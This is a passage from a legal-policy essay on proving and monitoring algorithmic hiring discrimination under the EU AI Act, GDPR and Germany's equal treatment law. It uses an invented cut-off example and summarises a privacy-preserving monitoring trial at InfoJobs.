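Article 4a also states that it does not oblige deployers of high-risk systems, or anyone covered only by the wider permission, to look for bias. An employer who suspects that a program disadvantages an ethnic group may prefer not to measure the effect, because the results could become evidence against the employer.

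### A hiring program and a rejected applicant

Suppose a software company sells a program that gives job applications a score from 0 to 100. The company tests it with a cut-off of 60 and finds only a small difference between men and women. A retailer buys the program but has too many applicants, so it interviews only those who score at least 80. The results are invented:

| | Cut-off | Women accepted | Men accepted | Ratio, women to men |
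|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's test | 60 | 48% | 50% | 0.96 |
| Retailer's applicants | 80 | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 0.60 |

Both rows describe the same program. This pattern can arise if men's scores are more spread out than women's, so that more men score very high and more score very low. If men and women had the same underlying chance of reaching 80, a gap as large as the retailer's would occur about one time in a thousand.

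The provider may have done everything Article 10 requires. But if a woman with 75 points sues the retailer, she challenges the retailer's cut-off of 80, and the pool is its 2,000 applicants. The provider's ratio of 0.96 describes a different rule and different people. The retailer would have to justify its own cut-off.

Once the rules apply, Article 26 will require the retailer to tell applicants that it uses the program. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. The woman might learn that a career break lowered her score by eight points. She could then use general labour market data to show that more women than men take such breaks, as the Court of Justice allowed in *Schuch-Ghannadan*. But an explanation of her own rejection need not include the acceptance rates of 6% and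 10%.

Article 77, as amended, lets equality bodies request documentation created under the Act from the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether anyone has breached equality law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. A test with the retailer's cut-off and applicants could reveal the ratio of 0.60, which the provider's documents would not contain.

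The equality body has to treat this information as confidential, so the woman might never see it. The information would be more useful where the body can bring a case itself, as Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman did against Svea Ekonomi. Otherwise she would have to ask the court to order disclosure under national law, or rely on the retailer's refusal to disclose, as *Meister* allows. Article 26 requires the retailer to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, although the logs need not record applicants' sex. The retailer would therefore have difficulty claiming that it knew nothing about how the program worked.

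According to a recital in the Act's text, published by the Council of the EU, classifying a system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU laws. If the provider never examined its data, that would not prove that the retailer's cut-off disadvantages women, but it could make it harder for the retailer to show that no less discriminatory method would have served its purpose.

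Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias, but it creates no exception to the ban on direct discrimination. The retailer therefore could not correct the disparity simply by lowering the cut-off for women.

### Monitoring without seeing anyone's ethnicity

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor hiring without revealing any applicant's ethnicity to the employer. Computer scientists and lawyers developed the method with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs.

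Consent is one of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, but it must be freely given. Job applicants may fear that they will be rejected if they refuse, so an employer generally cannot rely on their consent. He and colleagues therefore have an independent third party, such as a research centre, ask applicants for this data after they learn the result of their application. Answering is voluntary, and the employer does not find out who answered.

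The system uses multi-party computation, a set of techniques that lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Suppose the third party records an applicant's ethnic group as the number 2. It picks a random number, say 57, sends the employer 59 and keeps −57. It then deletes the original 2 and the separate record of the random number. Neither party can work out the group from its own number, but the two numbers add up to 2.

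The employer and the third party then run a protocol that combines the two numbers in encrypted form and counts how many people in each group were accepted. They see only the totals. Applicants who do not answer get the code −1, which the third party splits in the same way, so the employer's records look the same for everyone. The calculation leaves these applicants out. The method relies on the employer and the third party not pooling their numbers, and on the third party deleting the answers it briefly sees.

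On synthetic data, the results matched an ordinary calculation to within about a billionth. InfoJobs then ran the system on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers between January and June 2024. The run took about 46 minutes. The system calculated the make-up of the applicant pool, each group's visibility in the rankings, demographic parity, and equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified candidates.

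The trial showed that the calculations are practical on a large platform. It did not test the most difficult part of the proposal, because InfoJobs simulated the third party and the trial used only sex and age, which candidates had already given voluntarily, so nobody had to persuade applicants to disclose their ethnicity. The study also made no finding on whether hiring through the platform was discriminatory.

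Small numbers would be a problem in practice. The job offers in the trial had an average of 211 applications. If 10% of applicants disclosed their ethnicity, there would be about 21 answers per job, perhaps two of them from a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants. He and colleagues give a common formula for the margin of error of an acceptance rate:

±1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) / number of people in the group]

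If both minority applicants were rejected, their rate would be zero and so would the margin of error, as if two people were enough to measure the rate exactly. He and colleagues note that the formula needs larger samples and suggest other formulas for small ones. They also recommend minimum numbers and combining results across jobs or companies. But as with CDD, averaging can cancel out opposite disparities.

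Voluntary answers can also distort the results. Suppose an employer interviews 20 of 100 minority applicants and 160 of 400 others, or 20% and 40%. Half the successful applicants disclose their ethnicity, but only a tenth of the unsuccessful ones do. The data then contain 10 successful and 8 unsuccessful minority applicants, and 80 successful and 24 unsuccessful others. The rates appear to be 56% and 77%, and their ratio appears to be 0.72 instead of 0.50. Asking after the decision makes consent more credible, but the outcome may then influence whether applicants answer. He and colleagues propose statistical corrections for missing answers, which depend on assumptions about who doesn't answer.

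He and colleagues wrote their study while the 2026 amendments were still under negotiation. They expected the new permission to cover only training, validation and test data, which would leave consent as the main legal basis for monitoring a system in use. The final wording on deployers does not contain that limit, so an employer can argue that it may check real outcomes without consent. The position is less clear for providers of high-risk systems. Article 72 places the duty to monitor on them, but their permission still refers to the data duties in Article 10.

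### Are the legal standards too vague?

InfoJobs wanted thresholds that would trigger an alert when a disparity became too large. The team could not define legally appropriate thresholds, so it let users set their own and treated an alert as a sign of risk, not proof of discrimination.

In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2020), Zuiderveen Borgesius considers such open-ended standards a weakness because they are often difficult to apply. He also points out that a customer refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. He favours better enforcement and additional rules for particular sectors rather than one general rule for all algorithms.

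Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, value this flexibility. The retailer's figures support their view on thresholds. The program would have met a minimum ratio of 0.8 in the provider's test, although women did much worse at the retailer. If the same minimum were applied to each employer's own results, the retailer would fail, but so would small firms where chance could easily explain the gap.

The lack of information is a more serious problem than the lack of a threshold. A court can assess a gap between rates of 6% and 10% without a threshold, but only if someone gives it the figures. A rule for the hiring sector could require large employers to publish acceptance rates by sex and leave the courts to decide which gaps are unlawful.

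### Germany's equality law reform

Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), the 2006 law that implements the EU directives and under which many such claims would arise. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, first debated a reform bill in June 2026, and its legal affairs committee held a hearing on 5 October. Von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, concludes that the bill only partly achieves its aims of better protection and stronger enforcement.

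In November, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticised the bill in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday") for ignoring algorithmic discrimination. They describe a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its biometric identity check did not recognise him. They explain that face recognition software has higher error rates for marginalised groups because these groups are under-represented in the datasets.

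The AGG still applies to algorithms despite the omission, because its ban on indirect discrimination covers neutral criteria whether a person or a program uses them. But a claim is difficult to prove, as Galina Meister's case against a German company showed.

The bill would extend the deadline for making a claim from two months to four. Stein (2026), in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage*, thinks this change does not address the main problem. A longer deadline would give a rejected applicant more time to request an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but she would still need to get the group's acceptance rates elsewhere.
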